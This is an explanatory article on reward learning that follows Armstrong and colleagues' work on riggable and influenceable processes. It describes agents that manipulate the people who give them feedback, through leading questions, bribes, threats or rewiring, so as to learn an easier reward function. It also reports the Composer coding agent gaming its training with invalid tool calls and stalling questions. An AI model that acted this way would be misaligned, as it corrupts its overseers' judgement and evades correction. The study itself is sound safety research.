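# Uninfluenceable and Unriggable Reward Learning

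## Agents that learn their reward function while acting on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that alternately acts and observes the results, learns to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function determines how much reward each course of events brings. In the textbook setting, a designer writes this function beforehand and it never changes. In reward learning, the agent starts out uncertain about its reward function and infers it from what people tell it, such as their answers to questions or their ratings of its actions. Some systems finish learning the reward function before they start acting, while others do both at once. In the second kind, the agent's actions can affect which reward function it learns. One reward function may be much easier to satisfy than another, so the agent can gain by steering its learning toward the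 easier one.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalized this weakness in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* and proposed two properties of a learning process to protect against it, unriggability and the stronger uninfluenceability. The mathematics uses little beyond conditional probability, and one small example, a child asking a parent for career advice, illustrates much of it.

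### Why designers learn rewards from people

Armstrong and colleagues describe the usual cycle of designing a reward function. The designer starts with a proxy, a simple function that seems to match what the user wants. The agent finds an easy, unintended behaviour that scores well on the proxy. The designer adds a requirement, and the cycle starts again. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the agent's behaviour in this cycle reward gaming, because it exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing the function.

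A designer who learns the reward function from people doesn't have to foresee every loophole. The designer could collect the human data once, fit a reward function to it and freeze the result. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, can work this way. Later feedback, good or bad, can't change a frozen function. This is also a drawback, because people can only comment on behaviour they have seen, and a strong optimiser will produce behaviour they haven't seen.

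In what Everitt and Hutter call online reward modelling, the user supplies some feedback at each step, a reward model turns all the feedback so far into an estimate of the user's reward function, and the agent optimises its behaviour against that estimate. This approach is appealing because when the agent finds a loophole, the user sees it and gives feedback that closes it. The rest of the subject would be much simpler if designers could give up this advantage.

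### Feedback as something to aim at

An agent that learns its reward function while acting on it can get more reward in two ways. It can change the world so that the world scores better under its current estimate of the reward function, or it can change the feedback it learns from, so that its estimate shifts and the world as it stands scores better. The user wants the agent to do the first, but an optimiser has no built-in reason to prefer it.

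Feedback tampering means influencing the data or the people from which the agent learns its reward function, so as to change what it learns. A leading question is an everyday example. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a robot that can make paper clips more easily than pencils. It asks its supervisor which to make, and phrases the question so that almost anyone would answer "paper clips". The supervisor gives that answer, the reward model records a preference for paper clips, and the robot has an easier job. The supervisor answered freely, and the answer reached the reward model intact. But the supervisor would have given the same answer whatever they preferred, so it carried no information about their preferences. The 2018 report adds that a better reward model would have taken into account that only one answer was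 plausible.

An agent can bias what it learns from people in many ways. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists some that need no force, such as putting certain questions to certain people, asking when a respondent is tired or unusually alert, and using words that the respondent understands slightly differently. An agent that generalises from simple cases could also choose those cases. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of it, though the two situations are formally similar, so the agent could present whichever version yields the lesson it prefers. More extreme methods include bribes, threats and seizing the communication channel.

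Tampering may require only a small opportunity, and it may not look like an attack. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password. Because the correct password indirectly earns the algorithm reward, it has an incentive to tell the user the password before asking.

A milder, related problem has appeared in a commercial product, the coding agent Composer, which the company Cursor trains on interactions with real users. The training process originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, that is, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since part of its reward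 came from the edits it made. Under Everitt and Hutter's distinction, both cases look more like gaming than tampering, because Composer exploited the scoring rules and, as far as the account goes, did not change anyone's judgement. One would hope that an agent trying to learn its user's preferences would ask clarifying questions, but here the training rewarded them because they let Composer avoid risky edits.

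### The formal model

Armstrong and colleagues strip the situation down to a few objects. The agent and its surroundings interact for a fixed number of rounds, n. In each round the agent takes an action a and then receives an observation o, each from a finite set. A history is the sequence so far:

h_m = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 … a_m o_m

A complete history, h_n, covers the whole episode.

A policy π is the agent's side of the interaction, a rule giving the probability of each action after each history, written P(a | h_m, π). An environment μ is the world's side. It gives the probability of each observation after a history and an action, written P(o | h_m a, μ). Multiplying these probabilities round by round gives the probability of any history under a given policy in a given environment:

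P(h_m | π, μ) = ∏_i P(a_i | h_{i−1}, π) · P(o_i | h_{i−1} a_i, μ)

where h_{i−1} is the part of the history before round i.

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, that assigns a probability to each candidate environment. As observations come in, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to candidates that made the observations likely and less to the others. Averaging over the candidates gives the agent's forecast of what will happen under a policy, P(h_n | π, ξ).

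So far this is standard. The next two objects carry the reward learning.

Armstrong and colleagues define a reward function R as a map from complete histories to real numbers. Most of reinforcement learning assigns reward at each step, so their R corresponds to the total over an episode. This choice keeps the algebra short. It also means that a reward function the agent learns in the last round scores everything the agent did from the first round on, including any actions that led it to learn that reward function.

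A learning process ρ assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history, written P(R | h_n, ρ). Anything one would informally call a way of learning rewards must at least produce such probabilities, so this deliberately broad definition covers both careful statistical inference from thousands of human choices and the rule "adopt whatever the last person said". The result doesn't have to be true, and there doesn't even have to be a correct reward function to learn. The agent's policy affects the history, and the history determines the probabilities of the reward functions, so the agent's choices can influence its own goal.

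It remains to say what such an agent maximises. Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy as the expected reward under the reward function that the agent has learned by the end. This is their Equation 8:

V(h_m, ρ, π, ξ) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) · R(h_n)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The inner sum scores one complete history h_n by each reward function R, weights each score by the probability that ρ gives to R after that history, and adds the results. The formula then averages these sums over all the ways the episode could continue from h_m, weighted by their probability under the policy π. The history h_n appears twice in the inner sum, as the thing being scored and as the evidence that determines the weights. A policy can therefore raise V by leading to histories that the reward functions score more highly, or by shifting weight to reward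 functions that give higher scores.

The inner sum is a function from complete histories to numbers, so it is itself a reward function, which Armstrong and colleagues write as R^ρ. An agent that maximises Equation 8 therefore maximises a single fixed reward function, though an odd one. It makes no mistake in probability or planning, and a more capable agent would only do the same thing more effectively. Inspecting R^ρ also doesn't show whether the learning was sound, which is why the 2020 paper evaluates learning processes rather than the agent's rationality.

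The model makes the strong assumption that the agent knows how ρ works and can predict what each course of action would lead it to learn. Few trained systems have anything like this knowledge in explicit form. Everitt and Hutter, whose 2019 paper takes a similar approach to incentives, defend it by arguing that incentives indicate what agents will do as they become more capable. They grant that behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and even the random seed. Results in this framework therefore describe what an agent stands to gain, and experiments are needed to establish whether a particular system finds that gain.

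### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues use a running example with a single round. A child is deciding between the reward function R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, and R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. The child asks either the mother (action M) or the father (action F). The parent answers "banker" (observation B) or "doctor" (observation D), and the child permanently adopts the matching reward function. The four possible histories are MB, MD, FB and FD.

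Becoming a banker is the easier way to earn reward, by assumption. The example sets R_B at 10 and R_D at 1 for every history, which folds the whole later career into one number. The learning process takes the parent's word as final:

P(R_B | MB, ρ) = P(R_B | FB, ρ) = 1

P(R_D | MD, ρ) = P(R_D | FD, ρ) = 1

All the uncertainty is about what the parents would say. That gives four environments, with the mother's answer first in the subscript.

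| Environment | Mother's answer | Father's answer | Reward if the child asks the mother | Reward if the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | banker | banker | 10 | 10 |
| μ_BD | banker | doctor | 10 | 1 |
| μ_DB | doctor | banker | 1 | 10 |
| μ_DD | doctor | doctor | 1 | 1 |

The prior ξ assigns a probability to each of the four rows. Let p be the probability that the mother would say "banker", and q the probability that the father would. By Equation 8, asking the mother has a value of 10p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 9p, and asking the father has a value of 1 + 9q. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, asking the mother is worth 6.4 and asking the father 5.5, so the child asks the mother. In general, the child asks whichever parent is more likely to say "banker", regardless of which parent knows more about careers or about the child.

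### Origins

In 2011, Daniel Dewey described agents of this general type, which he called value learners. A value learner has a probability distribution over utility functions (equivalent here to reward functions) and a rule for updating it on its history of actions and observations. To choose an action, it considers the histories that might follow and scores each by the utility functions it would hold if that history came about, which is the idea behind Equation 8. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* shows why the agent has to score histories by its future utility functions. A drone must deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work, and it can find out which for a small penalty. Its present utility function favors both destinations equally, so finding out appears to be a waste. The information is worth getting only when judged by the utility function the drone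 will have afterwards. The post also warns of the danger when people supply the updates and the agent can influence those people. It proposes testing for this by asking whether, if the agent had a magic button that rewrote human brains, pressing it would have positive expected utility.

In 2015, Armstrong used the term "motivated value selection" for the danger that an agent will manipulate the process that sets its values, so that its current values partly determine its future ones. Starting the agent without values doesn't solve this, because it would then have no motive to do anything, including learn. In his example, an agent is split 50–50 between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it scores outcomes by its current, divided values, asking leads half the time to one cake (scoring 0.5) and half the time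 to three deaths (scoring 1.5), for an average of 1. Acting without asking leads to three deaths and scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong says this mistake is easy to make without noticing, and finds traces of it in Dewey's paper. Scoring outcomes by the values the agent will hold afterwards fixes this case, because asking then scores an average of 2 (half of 1 plus half of 3) and the agent asks. But if the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking scores only 1, for a single cake. Not asking still scores 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly divided until it is told the answer, so it doesn't ask and causes three deaths.

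## Riggable learning, where actions shift the expected result

The child who asks whichever parent is more likely to say "banker" and the agent that avoids being told to bake a cake can both predict which way an action will shift what they learn, and they choose the action for that effect. Armstrong and colleagues base a test of the learning process on this observation. The process is riggable if the agent's choices can shift the average of what it will learn.

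### The definition

After a complete history h_n, a learning process ρ leaves the agent with probabilities over reward functions. Weighting each function by its probability and adding them up gives a single function, the expected reward function:

e_ρ(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) · R

Reward functions can be added because each one is a list of numbers, one for every complete history. If the child ended up evenly split between R_B, which is 10 everywhere, and R_D, which is 1 everywhere, the expected reward function would be 5.5 everywhere.

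e_ρ(h_n) is a function that scores every history, including those that didn't happen, while R^ρ(h_n) from the previous section is a number, the score of the history that did happen.

By Definition 3 of the 2020 paper, ρ is unriggable for the prior ξ if, for every history h_m, the sum

Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) · e_ρ(h_n)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise ρ is riggable for ξ. So at any point in the episode, the agent can forecast the reward function it will hold at the end, on average, and the forecast doesn't depend on what it plans to do. An agent with an unriggable process can still choose whether to learn a lot or a little. It can't choose the average result.

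The parent example has only one round, so only the empty history needs checking. Here p and q are again the probabilities that the mother and the father say "banker". Asking the mother gives an average of pR_B + (1 − p)R_D, and asking the father gives qR_B + (1 − q)R_D. These are equal exactly when p = q, so the earlier probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 make the process riggable, though only slightly.

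Armstrong and colleagues consider the extreme case, a prior ξ3 that puts all its probability on the environment μ_BD. The mother is certain to say "banker" and the father is certain to say "doctor", so p is 1 and q is 0. The only possible histories are MB and FD, and the expected reward function is R_B after MB and R_D after FD. They remark that this is not really a learning process, since the child picks a career by picking a parent. The child also learns nothing about the world, having known both answers beforehand.

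The rule ρ, "adopt what the parent says", was the same throughout, and only the odds changed. Riggability therefore depends on both the learning process and the prior, and the definition uses the agent's own probabilities. Someone who knew the parents better than the child did might see that the choice of parent settles the career, even when the process is unriggable under the child's prior.

### Expected reward functions as a martingale

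If ρ is unriggable, the forecast from a history h_m needs no policy attached to it, and one can write it simply as e_ρ(h_m). These forecasts have a useful property. Suppose the agent takes some action a at h_m and then carries on by any policy it likes. Its forecast is still e_ρ(h_m), since no policy can change it. But the same forecast is also the average, over the observations o that might follow, of the forecasts the agent would hold next:

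e_ρ(h_m) = Σ_o P(o | h_m a, ξ) · e_ρ(h_m a o)

This equation holds for every action a. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Here the values are reward functions. The converse also holds: if some assignment of reward functions to partial histories satisfies the equation for every action, working backwards from the last round shows that all policies have the same average reward function.

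Ordinary beliefs behave this way automatically. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), gives the argument in a few lines. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E,

P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E)

The average of what one will believe after looking at the evidence must equal what one believes now. Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Fear was taken as proof that the accused was guilty, but so was a lack of fear, because witches were said to put on a bold front. The two outcomes can't both raise the probability of guilt. Yudkowsky concludes that no plan can make one expect, on average, to become more confident in a fixed proposition.

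A learning process can escape this law because of the word "fixed". The process ρ may be defined so that the child's reward function becomes R_B when the mother says "banker". That rule doesn't make it R_B when the child merely knows she would say that. The child's beliefs about the parents can then obey Bayes' rule while its reward function jumps in a direction the child foresaw.

One might try to repair this by letting the agent adopt its forecast straight away. Armstrong (2018), in *Reward function learning*, considers the repair and finds the catch. His robot can cook pizzas or wash away mud, and it can push levers that decide which of the two it is rewarded for. One could define its current reward function as the average of the ones its policy will lead to. That makes the updates Bayesian, in his sense that the present estimate equals the expected future one, but now the robot's reward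 function depends on its plans. If the reward functions learned at the end of the episode stay as they were, no definition can make the robot's process both Bayesian and independent of its policy. He reserves "unriggable" for processes that are both. (His earlier word for "riggable" was "biasable".)

Riggability also affects which training algorithms work. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action from the reward received at the time. The robot's best plan is to cook first and push the cooking lever afterwards, but its reward function is still undecided when it cooks, so Q-learning records the wrong reward for cooking. Armstrong notes that such an agent has to judge each action by the whole episode, and that Q-learning becomes usable again when the learning process is unriggable.

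### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong had arrived at a close relative of the martingale condition by 2015, from his example of cakes and deaths, which he calls Cake or Death. The agent there stays evenly divided even when it knows it would hear "cake". A Bayesian who could foresee an answer about an ordinary fact would already have moved. Armstrong compares this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says roughly that someone who knows what their future probabilities will be should hold them now. He asks for the same with values. Writing C(u) for "u is the correct utility function", he requires that for every utility function u and every action a,

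E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

and calls this conservation of expected ethics. Asking may still move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, provided the agent considers the two moves equally likely.

The philosopher Arntzenius (2007) defends a similar principle in *No Regrets*. He calls it Desire Reflection, and it is a version of the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. The researcher Ryan Carey pointed out its likeness to conservation of expected ethics in a comment on one of Armstrong's posts.

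Armstrong's law is a little stricter than unriggability. It requires the probability of each utility function to stay steady, while Definition 3 requires only the average function to stay steady. The two conditions are equivalent for two different reward functions, because the average determines the weights, but they can differ when there are more functions, as Proposition 6 will show.

Even the stricter law lets some bad behaviour through. In a variant of Cake or Death, the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and it will find out which is the easy one before it acts. If it never asks about its values, it makes three of the easy thing and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the right value is the hard one, and it will make a single item and score 1. So it doesn't ask. Yet the set-up is symmetrical between cakes and deaths, so asking leaves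 the expected probability of each at 0.5, and the agent has broken no conservation law. What asking changes is the probability of "cake" given that cakes are easy, which drops from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong's remedy is to demand conservation conditional on every fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

He was unsure how to build an agent that satisfies this demand, and whether the demand might be too strong to be useful. Such an agent would also want to learn its values only to make better decisions. If designers add an extra incentive to learn them, for instance so that the agent learns fast at the start, they bring back situations in which it prefers to avoid some information.

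*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) lists several actions that all pass the unconditional test. The agent considers two utility functions equally likely and learns which is right by asking people. It can refrain from asking, ask casually or ask emphatically. It can also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or a robot that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. The last action passes only because the odds are even. At 70–30, reversing every answer would shift the average to 30–70 and fail the test. Random rewiring passes at any odds, provided the robot assigns answers with those same odds. A value reinforcement learner, which treats reward as evidence about a fixed utility function, relies on a version of the same conservation law.

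### Giving up reward to learn an easier reward function

If the numbers in Cake or Death were reversed, with three cakes or one death on offer, the agent would want to hear "cake". Armstrong observed in 2015 that it would then scheme to get that answer and willingly sacrifice some utility to do so. The parent example is an extreme case of this.

Take the prior ξ3 again and suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point, whichever reward function the child ends up with. She might live further away. The scores are now:

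| Reward function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| R_B (banker) | 9 | 10 |
| R_D (doctor) | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher in both rows, but the child still asks the mother. This is because asking her leads the child to learn R_B, which gives 9, while asking him leads it to learn R_D, which gives 1. The child compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, never two cells in the same row. It would ask the mother at any penalty below 9.

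Armstrong and colleagues give a strict definition of sacrificing reward with certainty. The image of ρ is the set of all reward functions to which ρ gives nonzero probability after some complete history. A policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to a policy π, at a history h_m, if every reward function in the image scores the worst history that could follow under π above the best history that could follow under π′.

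The pizza robot does the same thing. After cooking, it travels east to push the lever, which earns no reward under either reward function and serves only to justify the cooking it has already done. It would have scored higher under both functions if it had stopped after cooking. Agents trained in a small gridworld version of the parent example also took extra steps to hear an answer they could predict.

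A riggable process doesn't always cause this. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.5 and the penalty is still 1, asking the mother is worth 5.4 and asking the father 5.5, so the child asks the father. The 0.1 difference in probability is worth 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 points to the child, which is less than the penalty.

### Proposition 6, and where its proof needs more

By Proposition 6, if ρ is unriggable, a policy that maximises the value V never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy.

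The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimal policy does sacrifice reward with certainty to some policy π. Then for each reward function R, the best score the optimal policy could get is below the worst score π could get, so some threshold g(R) lies strictly between them. Under π, every history scores above the threshold of whichever function the agent learns, so the value of π is more than the average threshold of the functions learned under π. Likewise, the value of the optimal policy is less than the average threshold of the functions learned under that policy. If the two averages are equal, π has a higher value than the optimal policy, which is a contradiction.

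In the penalty example, 9.5 can serve as the threshold for R_B and 0.5 for R_D. Under ξ3, the average threshold is 9.5 for asking the mother and 0.5 for asking the father. Asking the mother scores 9, which is below her average, and asking the father scores 1, which is above his, as the argument requires. But the averages are so far apart that the child still asks the mother. If the parents were equally likely to say "banker", the averages would be equal and the child would ask the father.

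The argument therefore depends on the average thresholds being equal. Armstrong and colleagues derive this from unriggability by extending g from single reward functions to mixtures of them, so that equal average functions get equal average thresholds. The extension works when each mixture can be made in only one way, as with two different functions, but not when two different mixtures add up to the same function. In that case, the proposition itself can be false.

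In a one-round example, the agent chooses action a or a′, and a fair coin, unaffected by that choice, lands heads (H) or tails (T). The agent learns one of four reward functions, depending on its action and the coin.

| Learned after | Function | Score of a′H | Score of a′T | Score of aH | Score of aT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a′H | R₁ | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| a′T | R₂ | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aH | R₃ | 3 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
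| aT | R₄ | 3 | 3 | −2 | 2 |

The average of R₁ and R₂ is (3, 3, 0, 0), and so is the average of R₃ and R₄, so the process is unriggable by Definition 3. Action a′ always earns 1, because the agent learns whichever function gives the coin's outcome the low score. Action a always earns 2, because the agent learns whichever function gives the outcome the high score, so a is optimal. But all four functions rank every result of a′ above every result of a. R₁ and R₂ give at least 1 to each result of a′ and 0 to each result of a, while R₃ and R₄ give 3 to each result of a′ and at most 2 to each result of a. The optimal agent therefore sacrifices reward with certainty, even though its learning process is unriggable.

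The problem is that the thresholds for R₁ and R₂ must lie between 0 and 1, and those for R₃ and R₄ between 2 and 3. Both pairs have the same average, so that average would need two different thresholds at once.

Conservation of expected ethics rules this case out because the agent's action decides whether R₁ has a probability of one half or zero. If no policy can change the probability of any single reward function, from any history, then the average thresholds are directly equal and the proof doesn't need mixtures. Every uninfluenceable process meets this stronger condition, as does every unriggable process with only two reward functions, including the career example.

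### Theorem 7, and the relabelling behind it

The milder odds showed that a riggable process can be harmless with the reward functions it happens to have. Theorem 7 concerns what happens when one swaps those functions for others. A relabelling σ replaces each reward function R with another, σ(R), and leaves the rest of the learning process alone. Where the child would have adopted R_B, it now adopts σ(R_B), on the same evidence and with the same probability. The relabelling has to be affine, which means that it preserves weighted averages:

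σ((1 − t)R + tR′) = (1 − t)σ(R) + tσ(R′)

By the theorem, the learning process ρ is riggable if and only if, for some affine relabelling, the optimal policy for the relabelled process sacrifices reward with certainty.

To prove that a riggable process has such a relabelling, Armstrong and colleagues construct one. They start from the longest history h_m at which two policies still lead to different average reward functions. After one more round the agent can no longer rig anything, so the two policies must differ in what they do immediately. Say that one takes action a, leading to the average function R₁, and the other takes a′, leading to a different average function R₂. (These are new functions, unconnected with the coin example.)

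Next they define a simple family of reward functions that differ only in a number c. Each function gives c to every history in which the agent takes a at h_m, c + 1 to every history in which it takes a′ there, and 0 to all others. Every function in the family therefore makes a exactly one point worse than a′.

The last step is to choose an affine σ that sends all the reward functions into this family, with c = 1 for R₁ and c = −1 for R₂. Such a map exists because R₁ and R₂ differ. Each relabelled function gives the same score to every history that follows a, so the agent's expected score for a depends only on the average function it learns there, and is 1. The expected score is −1 + 1 = 0 for a′ and 0 for any other action at h_m. The optimal policy therefore makes h_m as likely as it can and takes a there. Taking a instead of a′ scores one point less under every function the agent could learn,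 but it raises the average value of c by 2.

Applied to the child with odds of 0.6 and 0.5, where a is asking the mother, the construction gives these scores:

| Relabelled function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| σ(R_B) | 9 | 10 |
| σ(R_D) | −11 | −10 |
| Expected score | 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 |

The child, who sensibly asked the father before the relabelling, now asks the mother, though neither parent's answers have changed. With a tilt of only 0.1, the relabelling had to put the two reward functions 20 points apart to change the child's choice. Under ξ3, where the tilt is 1, a distance of 2 is enough. In this example the distance is always 2 divided by the tilt, which is the difference between p and q, so a process that is only slightly riggable needs reward functions that are very far apart.

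The theorem guarantees that a damaging set of reward functions exists, but the ones in the proof are artificial because they ignore everything except one choice. It doesn't follow that an agent with a riggable process and realistic goals will hurt itself. Still, a designer who tests a riggable process with one set of reward functions and sees no harm has learned little about how it would behave with another.

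The other half of the theorem says that an unriggable process has no such relabelling. An affine σ preserves averages, so the relabelled process is unriggable too, and Proposition 6 should then exclude any sacrifice. But the gap in Proposition 6 also affects this half, and the coin example refutes it with the identity relabelling, which leaves every reward function unchanged. The stronger condition on individual probabilities repairs this half as well, because σ can merge reward functions but can't make the probability of any of them depend on the policy.

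Armstrong and colleagues call σ injective, meaning that it never sends two different reward functions to the same one. Their conference version does too, and leaves the proofs to the longer text. But the σ in the proof sends all reward functions into a family with a single free number, so it must send some different reward functions to the same one. The paper's next remark, that relabelling preserves riggability in both directions "when σ is invertible", also suggests that "injective" is a slip. With finitely many histories, an injective affine map from the space of reward functions to itself is always invertible, so an injective σ wouldn't need that condition.

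The construction uses only the fact that σ is affine. If the process has finitely many reward functions, the map can also be made injective by replacing σ(R) with σ(R) + εR for a small positive ε. The new map is injective for all but a few values of ε. If ε is small enough, the optimal policy still takes a at h_m, and a′ still scores almost exactly one point higher than a under every relabelled function.

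## Uninfluenceable learning, where the reward function is a fact about the world

Unriggability is a condition on averages. It doesn't require the agent to be learning about anything in particular, and Armstrong's robot that rewires people at random can satisfy it. Armstrong and colleagues' stricter condition, uninfluenceability, requires the correct reward function to be a fact about the agent's environment, which the agent learns as it would any other fact.

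### The definition

A learning process ρ takes a history and returns a probability distribution over reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues add another rule, η, which takes an environment μ and returns a distribution over reward functions, written P(R | η, μ). The simplest kind of η assigns a single reward function to each environment.

The agent can't apply η directly, because it sees a history and never the environment itself. But Bayes' rule tells it how probable each candidate environment is after that history, and it can use those probabilities as weights:

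P(R | h_n, η, ξ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h_n, ξ)

By Definition 2 of the 2020 paper, ρ is uninfluenceable given the prior ξ if some η makes this equal to P(R | h_n, ρ) for every reward function R and every complete history h_n. The agent's uncertainty about its reward function then comes only from not knowing which environment it is in and from any randomness in η.

A candidate environment includes the people in it and how they would respond to anything the agent might do, so "what the mother would say if the child asked her" can be a fact about the environment.

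The definition requires that some η exist, but η need not match what anyone wants. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the 2020 paper, illustrates this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. One rule is to ask either guard immediately and take the answer as true. This is proper learning even if the guard turns out to be the liar, because what that guard would say is a fact and the answer reveals it. A more careful rule is to work out which guard is truthful and, once certain, ask that one, but the AI can manipulate this rule. Suppose the AI is nearly sure that the red guard is truthful and expects him to say "cake", while "death" would be easier to satisfy. It can avoid becoming certain, so that it never asks, or use the time before asking to force the guard to say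 "death".

### Two causal graphs

Armstrong and colleagues also show the difference with two causal graphs, in which each node is a quantity and each arrow points from one quantity to another that it directly affects. As Everitt and Hutter explain, Y can causally depend on X only if a chain of arrows leads from X to Y, and even then it might not.

The graph of a general learning process has an arrow from the policy π to every action and one from the environment μ to every observation. The actions and observations make up the complete history h_n. The history and ρ determine the reward function R, and R and the history determine the final reward. The policy therefore affects the final reward both through the history alone and through R. A tampering agent uses the route through R.

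In the graph of an uninfluenceable process, arrows run to R from μ and η, but not from the history. The agent can act within its environment but can't change which of the candidate environments it is in. So no arrow runs from its actions to μ, and no chain of arrows leads from the policy to the reward function.

The agent's beliefs about R still depend on the history, so it may have good reason to investigate. But in this case, asking a parent changes only how much the child knows about R, which is already fixed.

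Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Everitt and Hutter split each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data from the user, which carries information about the intended reward function. Their diagrams also give the intended reward function its own node. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) matches the two accounts by treating this node as part of the environment, since to the agent it is another hidden thing that affects observations. When the process is uninfluenceable, μ and η together play the same role in Armstrong and colleagues' diagram as the environment and intended reward function together play in Everitt and Hutter's.

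### Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable

Suppose that ρ comes from some η. Take any history h_m, any policy π and any single reward function R, and average the probability that the agent will end up giving to R:

Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) · P(R | h_n, ρ)

= Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) · P(μ | h_n, ξ)

= Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h_m, ξ)

The first step substitutes the formula from Definition 2 and reorders the sums. The next step applies conservation of expected evidence to the hypothesis "the environment is μ", which holds under every policy. The agent chooses its actions from the history alone, so its choices are no evidence about which environment it is in. In Bayes' rule, the probability of those choices multiplies the weight of every candidate environment by the same factor and cancels out.

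The last line doesn't contain π, so no policy can change the expected probability of R. The average of the reward functions, weighted by their expected probabilities, therefore doesn't depend on the policy either, which means the learning process is unriggable.

The calculation fixes the expected probability of each reward function separately, which is the stronger condition needed to prove Proposition 6. An agent with an uninfluenceable process therefore never sacrifices reward with certainty, even after the relabelling in Theorem 7.

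### Parents who agree and parents who might not

The child's rule is still "adopt what the parent says". Let the prior ξ1 give probability 1/2 to μ_BB, where both parents would say "banker", and 1/2 to μ_DD, where both would say "doctor". Let η assign R_B to μ_BB and R_D to μ_DD. If the child asks either parent and hears "banker", only μ_BB is left, so the formula gives R_B with certainty, just as ρ does. The same holds for "doctor", so the process is uninfluenceable. The parents' answer is in effect fixed before the child asks, and asking only reveals it.

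Now let ξ2 give probability 1/4 to each of the four environments, including μ_BD, where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and its opposite, μ_DB. Each parent says "banker" with probability 1/2, so the average reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the agent asks, which makes the process unriggable.

It is not uninfluenceable, which Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction. Suppose some η does produce ρ. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", μ_BB and μ_BD remain, each with probability 1/2, and ρ makes R_B certain. So

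½ P(R_B | η, μ_BB) + ½ P(R_B | η, μ_BD) = 1

Neither probability can exceed 1, so both must equal 1. In particular, η gives R_B probability 1 in μ_BD. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", μ_BD and μ_DD remain, each with probability 1/2, and ρ gives R_D probability 1. By the same reasoning, η must give R_D probability 1 in μ_BD. R_B and R_D cannot both have probability 1 in μ_BD, so no such η exists.

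The problem arises in the environment μ_BD, where the child becomes a banker or a doctor depending on whom it asks. No fact about that environment determines which career is right. The argument works whenever μ_BD or μ_DB has nonzero probability, so the four probabilities don't need to be equal.

| Prior | μ_BB | μ_BD | μ_DB | μ_DD | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | yes | yes |
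| ξ2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | yes | no |
| ξ3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

With this rule, the process is unriggable whenever μ_BD and μ_DB are equally likely, and uninfluenceable only when both are impossible. An unriggable but influenceable process thus rests on a coincidence, and a little information can upset it. Suppose that before asking anyone, the child finds the father's diary, which raises the probability that he would say "banker" from 0.5 to 0.8. Under ξ2 the mother's probability stays at 0.5, and the child can now rig the result by going to the father. Under ξ1 the diary is evidence about both parents at once, so both probabilities rise to 0.8 and the choice of parent still makes no difference. (Definition 3 checks every history, so if the model included the diary from the start, the process under ξ2 would already count as riggable.)

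Without a diary, though, the child could never tell ξ1 from ξ2. It asks only one parent, once, and under both priors that parent is equally likely to give either answer. The priors differ only in what they imply about the answer the child doesn't hear.

Medical trials pose a similar problem, because nobody observes how the same patient would have done both with and without the drug. In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, Ryan Carey suggested, as a guess, that uninfluenceability resembles a treatment having no effect on any individual, and unriggability resembles its having no effect on average. Under ξ2, choosing the father over the mother switches the child's career in one direction in μ_BD and in the opposite direction in μ_DB, so the two effects cancel. The comparison applies to the reward function that the environment fixes, not to the agent's beliefs about it, which an uninfluenceable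 learner can still change by looking.

### Winning at chess by losing

The child under ξ2 does nothing terrible, since neither parent offers better odds than the other. But Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong.

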